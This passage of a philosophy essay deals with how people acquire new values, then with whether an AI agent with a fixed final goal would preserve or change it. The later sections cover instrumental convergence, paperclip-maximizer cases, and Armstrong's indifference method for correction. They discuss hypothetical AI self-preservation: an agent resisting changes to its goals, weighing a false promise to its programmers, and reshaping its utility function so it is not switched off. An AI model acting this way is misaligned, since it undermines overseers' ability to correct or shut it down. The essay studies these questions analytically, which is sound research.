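Mill opened Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity and got more from them than he expected. Other people deliberately try to change what they care about. A woman who gets little from classical music may take a course on it because she hopes to come to love it. It is hard to say what her reason is. She doesn't yet value music for its own sake, or she wouldn't need the course. She may want what a love of music could bring her, such as the respect of her musical friends, but someone who wanted only their respect would be content to pretend to love music.

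Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a similar puzzle about knowledge. Meno says there is no point in inquiring into what you already know, and no way to begin inquiring into what you don't. Cowen (2018), interviewing the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything*, compares this puzzle with the problem about values that she works on. Socrates answers Meno with a story in which people learn by remembering what they knew before they were born. The matching story about values would be that the woman's love of music was latent in her all along.

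The music student seems to act for the sake of a value she doesn't have yet, which makes her harder to explain with a fixed list of values than Allport's sailor. He never set out to love ships, so everything he did could have served a value he already had. If the student really does act for a value she doesn't have yet, some of her actions don't come from the values she has when she acts, and she is a counterexample to the current-values reading as well as the starting-values reading.

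### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some experiences are transformative in two ways. A person can learn what they are like only by having them, and they change her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. Strohmaier and Messerli list others, such as going to war, receiving a cochlear implant and switching careers. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that a decision to have a child, or not to have one, isn't rational if it is based on what the person thinks having a child would be like for her.

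Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her finances will be stable over the next few years. She tries to work out the expected utility of having a child and of not having one:

| | Stable finances (0.7) | Unstable finances (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Child, if she would love being a parent | 9 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Child, if she would hate it | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |

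She can fill in the first row from experience. But she doesn't know which of the other two rows describes her, so she can't say whether having a child is worth more or less than 5.4. If she knew how likely she was to love being a parent, she could finish the calculation, and having a child would have the higher expected value at any probability above one half. Paul denies that she can know that probability.

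People usually judge how much they would like something by imagining what it would be like. Paul thinks that a childless person can't accurately imagine having a child, and that statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how one particular person will respond. Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013) adds that testimony from people like you doesn't help, because you can't tell how having a child will affect you until you have one. It also considers the cautious rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If regretting a child is worse than not having one, then under that rule everyone should stay childless, however much they want children.

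Paul knows that people also have moral and practical reasons for and against having children. She sets these aside because the unknown feeling of being a parent could be good or bad enough to outweigh them. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli doubt that it usually is. In an example of their method, a woman gives 40 percent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 percent to money and 25 percent to how parenthood will feel. Her partner wants a child and money favours neither side, so having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before she considers the feeling. Not having one scores 0.175, and could reach only 0.425 even if the feeling counted entirely against a child. This result depends on scoring every consideration between 0 and 1, which means that even a dreadful experience can't count for more than its 25 percent. The philosopher Villiger criticizes this limit. Strohmaier and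 Messerli say that Paul seems to accept the method itself. People in Reuter and Messerli's survey gave the feeling a fairly low weight, but Chituc and colleagues found evidence that people do so because the feeling is hard to judge, not because it matters little to them.

A more direct reply is that people can learn how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. Paul accepts this for extreme cases, such as an amputation without anaesthetic. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) points out that many people have helped look after younger siblings, nieces or nephews, that parents deciding on a second child know what the first was like, and that people are similar enough to learn from one another. Strohmaier and Messerli cite research in which about one parent in five regretted having children. If the woman took this as her own risk of regret and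 assumed that the other four in five loved being parents, the expected utility of having a child would be 0.8 × 8.4 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 7.2.

That is too optimistic, since parents can have no regrets without loving parenthood. Strohmaier and Messerli also cite evidence that parents' life satisfaction falls on average and stays lower for several years. These findings may not conflict, because parents who say they have no regrets are probably judging by values that parenthood gave them. So even perfect statistics about regret wouldn't settle whether the woman should go by those values or her present ones. Paul, quoted in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, calls the usual story about family planning "little more than pleasant fiction". That seems too strong if she means that other parents' experience is no guide at all, but she is right that it leaves open which values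 the woman should go by.

Paul's solution is to stop predicting whether one will enjoy the outcome and ask whether one wants to find out. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, can't know whether she will like it, but she can know whether she wants to discover its taste. A woman can also choose to have a child because she values discovering what it is like and who she will become. Strohmaier and Messerli object that this conflicts with Paul's own standard for an authentic choice, which requires a person to know the possible outcomes by experience or imagination. Someone who chooses for the sake of discovery hasn't done so. Paul could give up the standard, but then it is less clear why the woman shouldn't rely on what other parents tell her.

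Paul's solution is compatible with a fixed list of values, because people can value discovery before they discover anything in particular. It explains the music student less well. After three concerts she knows that she finds them dull, so if she only wanted to find out what concerts are like for her, she could stop there. She may want to discover what it is like to love music, but a love of stamps would be just as new to her, and she does not want to acquire one.

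### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, deals with the question of whose preferences should count. He proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their utilities. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Anne and her partner have long dreamed of starting a family. At the moment Anne would rather go on travelling, but she expects that if she had a baby, she would prefer to be settled with the child. She might weigh her selves like this:

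| | Weight | Settling down with a child | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should therefore keep travelling. Since she can't be sure what she will want later, Pettigrew lets her divide the weight of the future among several possible future selves. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she would adore family life and give it a utility of 5. Each of the two possible future selves then gets a weight of 0.15. The average for settling down rises to 1.85, while travelling stays at 1.6, so she should have the child.

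The main difficulty is choosing the weights. With the numbers in the table, travelling wins if present Anne has more than half the weight, and settling down wins if she has less. Pettigrew thinks that rationality in the strict sense puts few limits on the weights, so he looks for other considerations. A past self may deserve some weight because of the sacrifices she made, which Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* compares to a moral duty. A future self deserves more weight the more memories and values she shares with the present one. These ideas are sensible, but they don't determine whether Anne's present self should get 0.6 or 0.4, and her decision depends on it.

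Anne also needs a way to know that a 5 for her future self means more than a 2 for her present self. Without limits on such numbers, a future self could settle the decision just by being enthusiastic enough. If a pill would make Anne love jigsaw puzzles so much that her future self gave taking it a utility of 50, even a weight of 0.3 would add 15 to the average for taking it. Pettigrew can reply that a self who cares only about jigsaws shares few of Anne's values and so should get very little weight. But under the same rule, the more the course changes what the music student cares about, the less her later self counts when she decides whether to take it.

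### Callard's music student

Paul and Pettigrew are mainly concerned with someone who makes a decision and is different afterwards. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects this picture, in which a person decides once to be changed and the change then takes its own course. She told the interviewer Richard Marshall that she couldn't have decided to become a philosopher, because she didn't know what a philosopher was or why anyone would want to be one. By the time she knew, she already was one. But she doesn't think the change was entirely the work of outside forces, because learning to care about philosophy was hard work that she did herself. She calls such work aspiration, and thinks it is more like learning than deciding.

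Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class. To get through a symphony, she promises herself chocolate or imagines making a dramatic entrance at a concert hall, tricks that someone who already loved music wouldn't need.

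Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, introduces a new kind of reason to explain what Jane is doing. A proleptic reason is an admittedly defective version of the reason that a person expects to grasp later. It has two "faces". One appeals to Jane as she is now, for example through the grade or the wish to seem cultured. The other is the value of music itself, as she will appreciate it if she succeeds. Explaining why Jane listens takes both, because she doesn't yet love music but, unlike Brad, she isn't listening only for the grade. Callard says that an aspirant is embarrassed that grades still motivate her and is trying to become someone who doesn't need them.

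Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, which aims at something whose value the person fully grasps in advance. A man who wants to make a million dollars, and knows what he wants it for, may work as hard as Jane, but once he has the money he will judge it by the values he started with. The same is true of someone who joins a gym only to protect her health. Stigler and Becker's listener, who treats dull hours of music as an investment, also counts as ambitious. Ambition can turn into aspiration when someone enters a career for the salary and then sees how much there is to learn about the life that goes with it. Callard does not count the young person who goes to Europe to "find herself" as an aspirant, unless she hopes to find something more specific.

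Jane's practice makes sense only as part of a longer process. Suppose she spends an evening with a forty-minute symphony and a bar of chocolate. On its own, the evening is poorly spent, because she hardly enjoys the symphony, could eat the chocolate without it, and won't come to love music in one night. It makes sense as one of many such evenings, just as playing a scale makes sense as part of learning the piano. Decisions are also part of this process. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains that, for Callard, the moment when a couple say "let's go for it" and try for a baby comes in the middle of a longer change. They have already been imagining parenthood, reading about it and watching other people's children.

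### The challenge to internal reasons

Williams tied a person's reasons to the motives she already has. Callard argues that proleptic reasons don't fit his account, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one has now. She compares two women who enjoy music to the same small degree. One of them, Sue, is content with that, while the other wants to appreciate music more. Only the second woman has a reason to take a music class. Callard says their present desires for music can't explain this difference, because those desires are equally weak. The second woman also can't reach the reason she is aiming at by deliberating, even in Williams's generous sense of deliberation, because she can't yet imagine what a music lover finds in music.

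Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, answers that the two women don't have the same motives. The second is dissatisfied with how little she appreciates music, and a dissatisfaction that gets her to enrol in a class is one of her motives. So Williams can say that she has an internal reason to take the class.

Callard anticipated something like this when she told Marshall that Jane's dissatisfaction with her motives is an attempt to acquire a desire, rather than another desire she already has. She compares Jane to an arrow in flight. On the view she attributes to Aristotle, the arrow's movement is more than a series of facts about where it is at each instant. Similarly, she thinks a list of what Jane wants at each moment leaves out the fact that Jane is coming to want something else.

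The comparison may help the other side. A physicist describes an arrow at one instant by its velocity as well as its position, and can predict its path from the two. A description of Jane at one moment could likewise include how she is trying to change. People who attempt something normally want to succeed at it, so it is hard to see how Jane could be trying to acquire a love of music without wanting one.

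### Whether people can create their own values

Callard also uses aspiration to answer an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they are like. Suppose Jane is responsible for loving music because she chose to become a music lover. She must have based that choice on values she already had, such as a love of learning. To be responsible for the result, she must be responsible for those values too, so she must have chosen them on the basis of still earlier ones. This can't go on forever in a finite life, so her first values must have come from her genes or her upbringing, and everything she chose afterwards depends on them.

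Aspiration seems to make the problem worse. If Jane's love of music follows from her earlier values, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how she could have created it herself.

Callard answers that both halves of this dilemma assume the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She thinks the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. The Jane who is bored by symphonies is trying to live up to the Jane who loves music, much as a beginner at the piano tries to do what an accomplished pianist does. Jane's new value then doesn't have to follow from her old ones, and it is still her own work because she has spent years trying to acquire it.

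This account explains how a person can help make her own values, but it answers Strawson less well. He can ask why Jane stuck with the class when others dropped out. Perhaps she was patient, or her father played records at dinner, and she chose neither. Callard concedes, as Wolfson points out, that aspiration begins before the aspirant can control it. She claims only that people are partly responsible for what they become, and more so when they have had fewer advantages. On this view, a child from a musical family deserves less credit for loving a piece of music than one who struggled to learn about it. That is reasonable, but someone can accept it and still agree with Strawson that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they become.

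The answer also requires that some later selves have got things right. A later Owen Wingrave, devoted to his family's military honour, could look like a standard for the young recruit. Callard says that nobody can aspire to bad values, because aspiration is a kind of learning and you can't learn what isn't so. On her view, an aspiring gangster is merely ambitious for money and power. Thomason worries that this moralizes the idea. The singer Lemmy Kilmister said that his band Motörhead would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and they could have worked for years towards an ideal of loudness and speed that most people wouldn't recognize as good. Someone who doubts that there are facts about which values are worth having can still accept much of what Callard says about how people acquire them, but can't treat a later self as a standard beyond one person's taste.

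### Whether ordinary motives are enough

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values but doubts that this raises any special puzzle. He describes how he came to love running, which he once detested so much that he wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and facing a challenge, and he wanted to enjoy the running too. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he began to notice things he liked about it, such as his control over his own fatigue. At each stage he had enough reason to run, though the reasons changed. He agrees with Callard that a weak desire to run can't by itself explain why someone tries to strengthen that desire. But he argues that people almost never act on one desire alone, so a single desire doesn't have to explain a project of several months.

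Katsafanas also questions the idea of one reason with two faces. Callard argues that Jane's two reasons aren't simply added together, since someone who loved music and also wanted a grade would be a different case. Katsafanas replies that ordinary reasons often combine without simply being added together. A good tennis player wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat her. She could play against children if she only wanted to win, or put stones in her shoes if she only wanted difficulty. She wants a challenge she can meet, and nobody thinks this requires a new kind of reason.

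Katsafanas also thinks Jane can act intentionally and reasonably without being able to say what is good about music. A man can pick a quarrel with a friend on purpose without understanding the old jealousy behind it. Katsafanas thinks it is enough that Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to find out why.

Wolfson agrees, and argues that Callard loses sight of her own point that aspirants partly grasp the value they are after. Wolfson says that Callard explains this partial grasp by replacing it with a full grasp that the person will have later. But someone with a partial grasp already has something to act on. Jane may once have heard a piece that moved her, or one that both baffled and intrigued her, or she may have read a critic who heard more in a concert than she did. If asked why she is taking the class, she can say that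 music interests her and she wants to hear more in it. She may find this answer quite satisfying, even if she expects a fuller one in a few years. When her enthusiasm fades, she can remind herself of what drew her in, or conclude that music isn't for her after all.

Callard's own Jane is less interested in music than this. Wolfson thinks that she mainly feels guilty about not appreciating something she believes to be good. That guilt could also get her to the class, but her concern would be with herself, and the subject could just as well be stamps or snail racing. Either way, he says, she has an ordinary present motive. The only person he thinks would need a proleptic reason is someone who has no interest in music and no wish to improve herself but still acts because of music's value. He doubts that we should call such a person rational.

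Callard could reply that Wolfson has left out the Jane she meant. We can test this by asking what would make Jane give up. If she were merely curious, she would probably stop once the symphonies had bored her for long enough, and if she were vain, she would stop once people took her for a music lover. Callard's Jane would carry on in both cases because she thinks she is missing something in music. But then she already cares about not missing it. This motive is more admirable than vanity and may last longer than curiosity, but it is no more mysterious than either.

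Thomason also questions how many changes of value come from aspiration. Someone may start getting up early because she has no other time to exercise, find that she has more energy, and later realize that she has become a morning person without trying to. Even people who do try to change can be unsure what they are doing. Callard distinguishes trying to like yoga from pretending to like it, but Thomason points out that a beginner may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. She suspects that academics tend to overestimate how often people plan such changes. If she is right, Jane's case is unusual and the sailor's is closer to the norm.

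### Whether this rescues the fixed list

The critics successfully defend the current-values reading. If Jane goes to class out of curiosity, a mild liking for music or a wish to be better, then each thing she does comes from something she cares about at the time, and she is not a counterexample to the view that people always act on the values they have.

The starting-values reading is no better off. Katsafanas tells his story about running to show that his reasons were ordinary, but he started out wanting only what came with running and ended up loving it for its own sake. Wolfson also allows that a person can begin from guilt or vanity and end with a desire she didn't have before. Both explain how someone can set out to acquire a final value she doesn't yet have, and both take for granted that people do acquire it.

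Jane's values have changed even if, as a defender of the fixed list might say, she liked music a little from the start and so always had it on her list. In that case she never thought music worthless, and she isn't an example of step 1. But if she used to value an evening of music at 1 and an evening's rest at 4, and now values the music at 8, she will spend her evenings differently, and nothing on the original list explains why. If every number on the list can change, the list is fixed only in that it gains no new entries.

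The defender could instead say that Jane has always wanted to appreciate whatever is worth appreciating, and that her love of music derives from this wish. We can test this claim by supposing that she stops caring about being a cultivated person. If she would then cancel her concert tickets without regret, her love of music is derived. If she would keep going, and be sorry when illness kept her at home, she has acquired a new final value, even though the old wish first got her to the class.

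All these explanations depend on Jane having some motive to look beyond her present tastes, such as curiosity, admiration for her friends or dissatisfaction with herself. Someone who cared only about chess would have no reason to sit through the first symphony unless it improved her chess.

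## Whether an agent with a fixed final goal would ever change it

A woman who cared only about chess would have a reason to stay out of the concert hall if she knew that symphonies would make her love music and neglect her game. Writers on artificial intelligence have generalized this argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several "drives" that he expected nearly every advanced AI to have, whatever its designers had built it to do. *Instrumental succession* explains that he meant tendencies, not conscious urges. One such drive is to protect its own utility function. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books it used to collect, so a book-loving agent that sees the arsonist coming has good reason to stop him.

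Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He called preserving one's goals a "convergent" instrumental value, one that serves so many different final goals that we can expect agents to pursue it even when we don't know what their goals are. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists it alongside self-preservation and acquiring resources. The argument covers only final goals, not derived ones such as giving penicillin.

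### Paperclips and thumbtacks

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make paperclips, and it considers switching to thumbtacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that it needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. It hasn't switched yet, so its criterion is the number of paperclips. Say the results would be these:

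| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Change the goal | 20 | 500 |

By the agent's present measure, keeping its goal of making paperclips scores 100 and switching to thumbtacks scores 20. By the measure it would have after switching, switching scores 500 and keeping the goal scores zero. The agent isn't missing an opportunity by keeping its goal, because the 500 counts thumbtacks, which are worthless to it when it makes the choice. The altered agent would approve of the change, but that approval doesn't matter to the present agent because it produces no paperclips.

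Engineers could build an agent that counts differently. Let V(t) again be the agent's values at time t, with the choice at time 0, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the later states of the world. The agent could score the future in either of two ways:

present measure = V(0)(s₁) + V(0)(s₂) + …

moving measure = V(1)(s₁) + V(2)(s₂) + …

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what each kind of agent would do if it could rewrite itself. An agent that uses the moving measure will give itself goals that are easier to satisfy. It scores keeping the paperclip goal at 100 and changing it at 500, so it changes the goal, and it would score higher still if it came to value grains of sand. An agent that uses the present measure and foresees how a change would affect its later conduct has no incentive to make its goals easier.

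An agent that uses the moving measure hardly has paperclips as its final goal, because it wants a high score whatever the score is for. But people don't use the present measure alone. Anne, who was deciding between a child and more travel, gave her future self nearly a third of the weight, which wasn't obviously irrational. So the argument applies to agents that judge everything by their present values, which not all agents have to do.

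In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected intrinsic desires would tend to do. He found that instrumental rationality biases such an agent towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. To see how this could happen, suppose the agent will choose tomorrow between two outcomes, worth 10 and 0 by its present desires. If it keeps those desires, it will get the 10. If random new desires replace them, it is equally likely to choose either outcome, so it can expect only 5. Keeping its desires is therefore worth 5 to it, and it would refuse to change them for a reward worth 4 but agree for one worth 6.

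### Totschnig on goals and the understanding of the world

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects the view that an artificial agent cannot rationally change its final goal. Engineers call a car autonomous if it can find its way through traffic without help, even though they chose its goal of driving safely from one place to another. Philosophers since Kant have used the word for the capacity to give oneself a law, as a person does when she decides to devote her life to knowledge or justice. Totschnig argues that an AI could in principle be autonomous in Kant's sense, but he does not claim that anyone could build such an AI today.

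Totschnig argues that an agent has to interpret its goal through its view of the world, and that this view develops. Human beings revise their final goals as they come to understand the world and themselves better. A general artificial intelligence would, by definition, develop a general understanding too, so it might also revise its goal. Totschnig thinks the writers who deny this make questionable assumptions about what goals and values are.

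Totschnig, following the philosopher Steve Petersen, argues that even a goal as simple as making paperclips is open to interpretation. Suppose the agent at first thinks of paperclips as bent steel wire. It then learns what people use them for and discovers that plastic ones hold paper just as well. It can make 100 clips from steel or 300 from plastic. If only steel clips count, using steel yields 100 paperclips and using plastic yields none. If plastic clips count too, using plastic yields more. The agent can't choose between these readings by asking which would produce more paperclips, because the answer depends on what counts as a paperclip, and its original goal doesn't specify that.

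This gap in the argument for goal preservation is real but may be narrow. An agent that values steel clips could come to value plastic ones in this way, and perhaps anything that keeps papers together, but it is harder to see how it would come to value justice. Designers could also close the gap by defining a paperclip as a set weight of steel in a certain shape. Such an agent might understand why people find its project absurd and treat this as one more fact about people. Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to it if it were about to turn your atoms into paperclips and let you argue for your life. You could only point out a mistake in its arithmetic or show that sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

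Totschnig's agent would give up paperclips altogether only if a better understanding of the world changed what it cares about, and not just how it pursues it. Hume and Sinhababu deny that reasoning alone can do this in people. McDowell thinks a person can come to see a reason she could not see before, so his view makes such a change in Totschnig's agent easier to accept. But even if understanding changes people's final values, an artificial agent may revise its values by a quite different rule. A person who learns how animals suffer can already feel pity, which the paperclip maker may be unable to feel.

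Totschnig also holds that goals get their force from higher values. An engineer who has lived for building dams may stop when she learns that they harm life in rivers, because she values living things. In the terms used here, building dams was then not a final value for her, or at least not her only one. We can ask of the higher value, as we did of paperclips, whether the agent would ever choose to give it up. Totschnig considers several ways a superintelligent agent might acquire its values, some of which would make those values permanent. Such an agent would replace its goals according to fixed values, much as Stigler and Becker's listener takes up music while her basic tastes stay the same.

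### Dennis's response

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, answers Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that people will probably build AIs that change their utility functions, but for more mundane reasons. No agent can have a perfect model of the world, because such a model would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent may therefore wrongly predict that an action won't change its goal. For example, the paperclip maker might install an update to bend wire faster, and the update might unexpectedly make it value thumbtacks.

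Dennis also doubts that capable agents will always maximize expected utility. When time is short, an agent may do better to take an action that is good enough than to spend hours looking for the best one. It may also avoid risk. Suppose it can keep its goal and face an even chance of making 200 paperclips or none, or accept a different goal and make 60 for certain. Keeping the goal yields 100 on average, but a cautious agent might take the 60. It would then be changing its goal deliberately, but to secure paperclips rather than because it had come to value the new goal.

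Other programs don't maximize anything. In the branch of AI called planning, a goal is usually a description of a state of the world, which the program either achieves or doesn't. Such a program might aim for enough paperclips instead of as many as possible. It needn't have a single final goal, though Dennis notes that there is no widely agreed method for it to add new goals to its list.

Dennis then asks how a programmer might represent Totschnig's values. One way is to arrange utility functions in a hierarchy. The agent maximizes paperclips to serve humanity, a goal set by a higher function, and switches to making something else when it judges that humanity has enough. Dennis expects that Totschnig would deny full autonomy to this agent, since the function at the top never changes. She isn't sure he would be right, because an agent that took up and dropped projects for the good of humanity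 would look autonomous to most people, and philosophers haven't agreed on what autonomy is.

A programmer could also write values as rules. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues proposed an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if the choice breaks the laws of war. Rules like these usually restrict how a system pursues its goal. Dennis sees no reason in principle why a system couldn't use them to choose new goals, but she says how this would work is an open question. An agent might choose its goals freely and still be safe if people could write its values and make them permanent, but people could no longer be sure of shaping those values if the agent worked them out for itself.

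### Would not change and cannot change

Bostrom and Omohundro argue that a sufficiently rational agent will not choose to change its final goal except in special circumstances. But the goal could still change without the agent choosing it. The arsonist may get past the book lover's defenses. A cosmic ray may flip a digit in the agent's memory, or the agent may make the kind of mistake that Dennis describes. An agent that is certain to lose by a change has a reason to guard against it, but the change may happen anyway, just as many things happen to people who had reasons to guard against them.

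A permanent goal also doesn't show that an agent has chosen to preserve it. If designers put the goal in a chip that the agent can't reach, the agent will keep its goal whether or not it has a reason to.

Most of the human cases show that an agent's final values can change, but they are very weak evidence about whether an ideal agent would choose to change them. Allport's sailor went to sea for his wages and came to love ships without having chosen to. The children who came to enjoy chilli didn't compare their present tastes with the ones they were about to acquire. Callard's music student is more relevant because she sets out to change what she cares about, but she already wants to appreciate music, so the change serves her present wishes. A counterexample to goal preservation would be a person who saw that a change was bad by everything she now valued, could prevent it, and let it happen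 without being weak-willed or confused.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that someone who abandons a final goal need not be irrational. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom wants his instrumental convergence thesis to cover agents with almost any final goal, however pointless, so he can't assume that they choose their ends well. He has to show that an agent that abandons its goal fails to take the means to it, and Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it doesn't.

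In one of their examples, slightly simplified, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will wake up on the second without the goal. She paints half the wall, doesn't press the button, and on the second day leaves the rest unpainted. She was painting on the first day, when she had the goal, and had lost the goal by the second, so they say there was no time at which she had a goal and failed to take the means it required.

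The obvious answer is that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so she has to keep the goal in order to achieve it. In terms of the paperclip maker, she is choosing 20 over 100 by her own current measure.

Southan, Ward and Semler foresaw this answer, which they call the delay objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself today of something she will need tomorrow. If she threw away her brush, for example, she would wake up still wanting a blue wall but unable to finish it. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. Abandoning the goal doesn't make her fail at it while she still has it, and by the time the wall is left half-painted, she no longer has the goal of a blue wall.

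It's hard to see why this should matter to Marian on the first day. She gets half a blue wall whether she throws away the brush or gives up the goal. She wanted a blue wall, and avoiding the experience of failure was never her aim. Her critics can also point out that means-rationality concerns the steps a person takes, not whether she ends up failing. A man who takes no steps to catch his train is irrational even if the train is late and he catches it.

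The exception is more plausible for other goals. A man who plans to have pizza tonight loses nothing if his appetite has gone by the evening. Derek Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence, meaning that the man wants pizza only if he still wants it when the time comes. A father's wish for his children to do well is different, because he would be horrified by a drug that made him stop caring about them. Marian can let go of her wish for a blue wall without making a mistake if it is like the wish for pizza, but she has a reason to press the button if it is like the father's wish.

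An agent that maximizes a utility function defined on the future of the world is like the father. Its function gives a number to every outcome, including those in which it has a different function, and abandoning its goal gets a lower number. The planning programs that Dennis describes could be closer to the pizza eater. Such a program might have a rule to take the necessary steps to every goal on its list but no rule about deleting a goal, so deleting one would break no rule. The timing problem therefore shows that an agent can be rational in a fairly thin sense without protecting its goals, but the paperclip maker still has a reason to keep its goal, because its utility function ranks giving it up lower.

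Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, but this is compatible with the agent usually having some reason to keep them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin sets out the usual view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. If keeping a goal makes an agent more likely to achieve it, the agent will often have such a reason to keep it. Sharadin thinks that the leading accounts of promoting a goal don't support Bostrom's more alarming conclusions, such as that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to seize extreme amounts of resources.

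*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists both papers and Gallow's as opposing the thesis of instrumental convergence. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), such critiques don't remove the worry about safety, but they change what supporters of the thesis need to show by experiment. That seems right for goal preservation. Whether a given machine would defend its goals depends on whether it evaluates the future by its present values, and we can't learn that from an argument about rational agents in general.

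### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent with several final goals can have a good reason to get rid of one. A man who loves gambling for its own sake and also loves his family may hope to stop caring about gambling, and pay a therapist to help him, because he expects the change to serve his present values better overall. So an argument for goal preservation applies to an agent's goals as a whole, and is consistent with the agent giving up one goal for the sake of the rest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a similar point about survival, which may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole.

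Even an agent with a single goal may do better by changing it if other agents can see the change. Omohundro allowed for this from the beginning, suggesting that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge uses up resources, and let an opponent see that it had done so. The opponent might then decide not to attack.

Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-making AI whose programmers realize how clever it has become and consider switching it off. To add numbers to their example, suppose there is a 0.9 probability that they will switch it off if it keeps caring only about paperclips, and that it will make 100 paperclips if they leave it on. It can then expect to make 0.1 × 100 = 10 paperclips. If it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, they will leave it on, and it will make 50. It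 makes the change because 50 paperclips are better than 10 by its original utility function.

Pretending to care about the programmers while keeping its old goal probably wouldn't work. In the story, the agent first thinks of promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was too strong to switch off, and the programmers would probably realize this. Miller and colleagues give a starker example, in which a villain holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that can read your utility function. You can satisfy him only by actually changing what you want. So changing its goal serves the agent's old goal only if other agents can at least partly observe its values, and if how they treat it depends on what they see.

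The new goal remains after the danger has passed. The paperclip maker eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for any hidden mechanism its former self might have planted to restore the old goal. It at first judged the change only by its effect on paperclips, but it now has a final value that it didn't have before, and it will defend that value as it once would have defended the old one.

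How much an agent changes its goal depends on the other agents around it. If it is far stronger than the rest, it doesn't need to please them, so it keeps its goal. If it has a few powerful rivals, it makes some concessions. Miller and colleagues suggest that under fierce competition among many similar agents, each might give up nearly all of its original goal to survive, until they all wanted almost the same thing. This is speculation about agents that don't exist, but it shows that a strict maximizer can end up with a different goal by faithfully pursuing its present one.

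Designers could also try to build an agent that doesn't mind a change. Stuart Armstrong, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), considered agents whose values people are meant to correct over time. Such an agent has a motive to interfere with the correction, for the reason Omohundro gave. Armstrong's remedy is to make it indifferent by adding a compensating amount to its score whenever the change happens:

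compensation = what it expects by the old measure if nothing changes − what it expects by the new measure if the change happens

With the numbers used for the paperclip maker, that is 100 − 500 = −400. The agent scores 500 − 400 = 100 if the change to thumbtacks happens and 100 if it doesn't, so it gains nothing by resisting the change or causing it. After the change, it makes thumbtacks as eagerly as it once made paperclips, because subtracting 400 from every outcome doesn't affect which one is best.

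A drawback of indifference is that the agent won't repair a broken switch that lets people change its goal if the repair means making one fewer paperclip. But the method does show that an agent can maximize a score consistently without defending its current goal, if the designer builds the willingness to change into the score.

### Values that come from training

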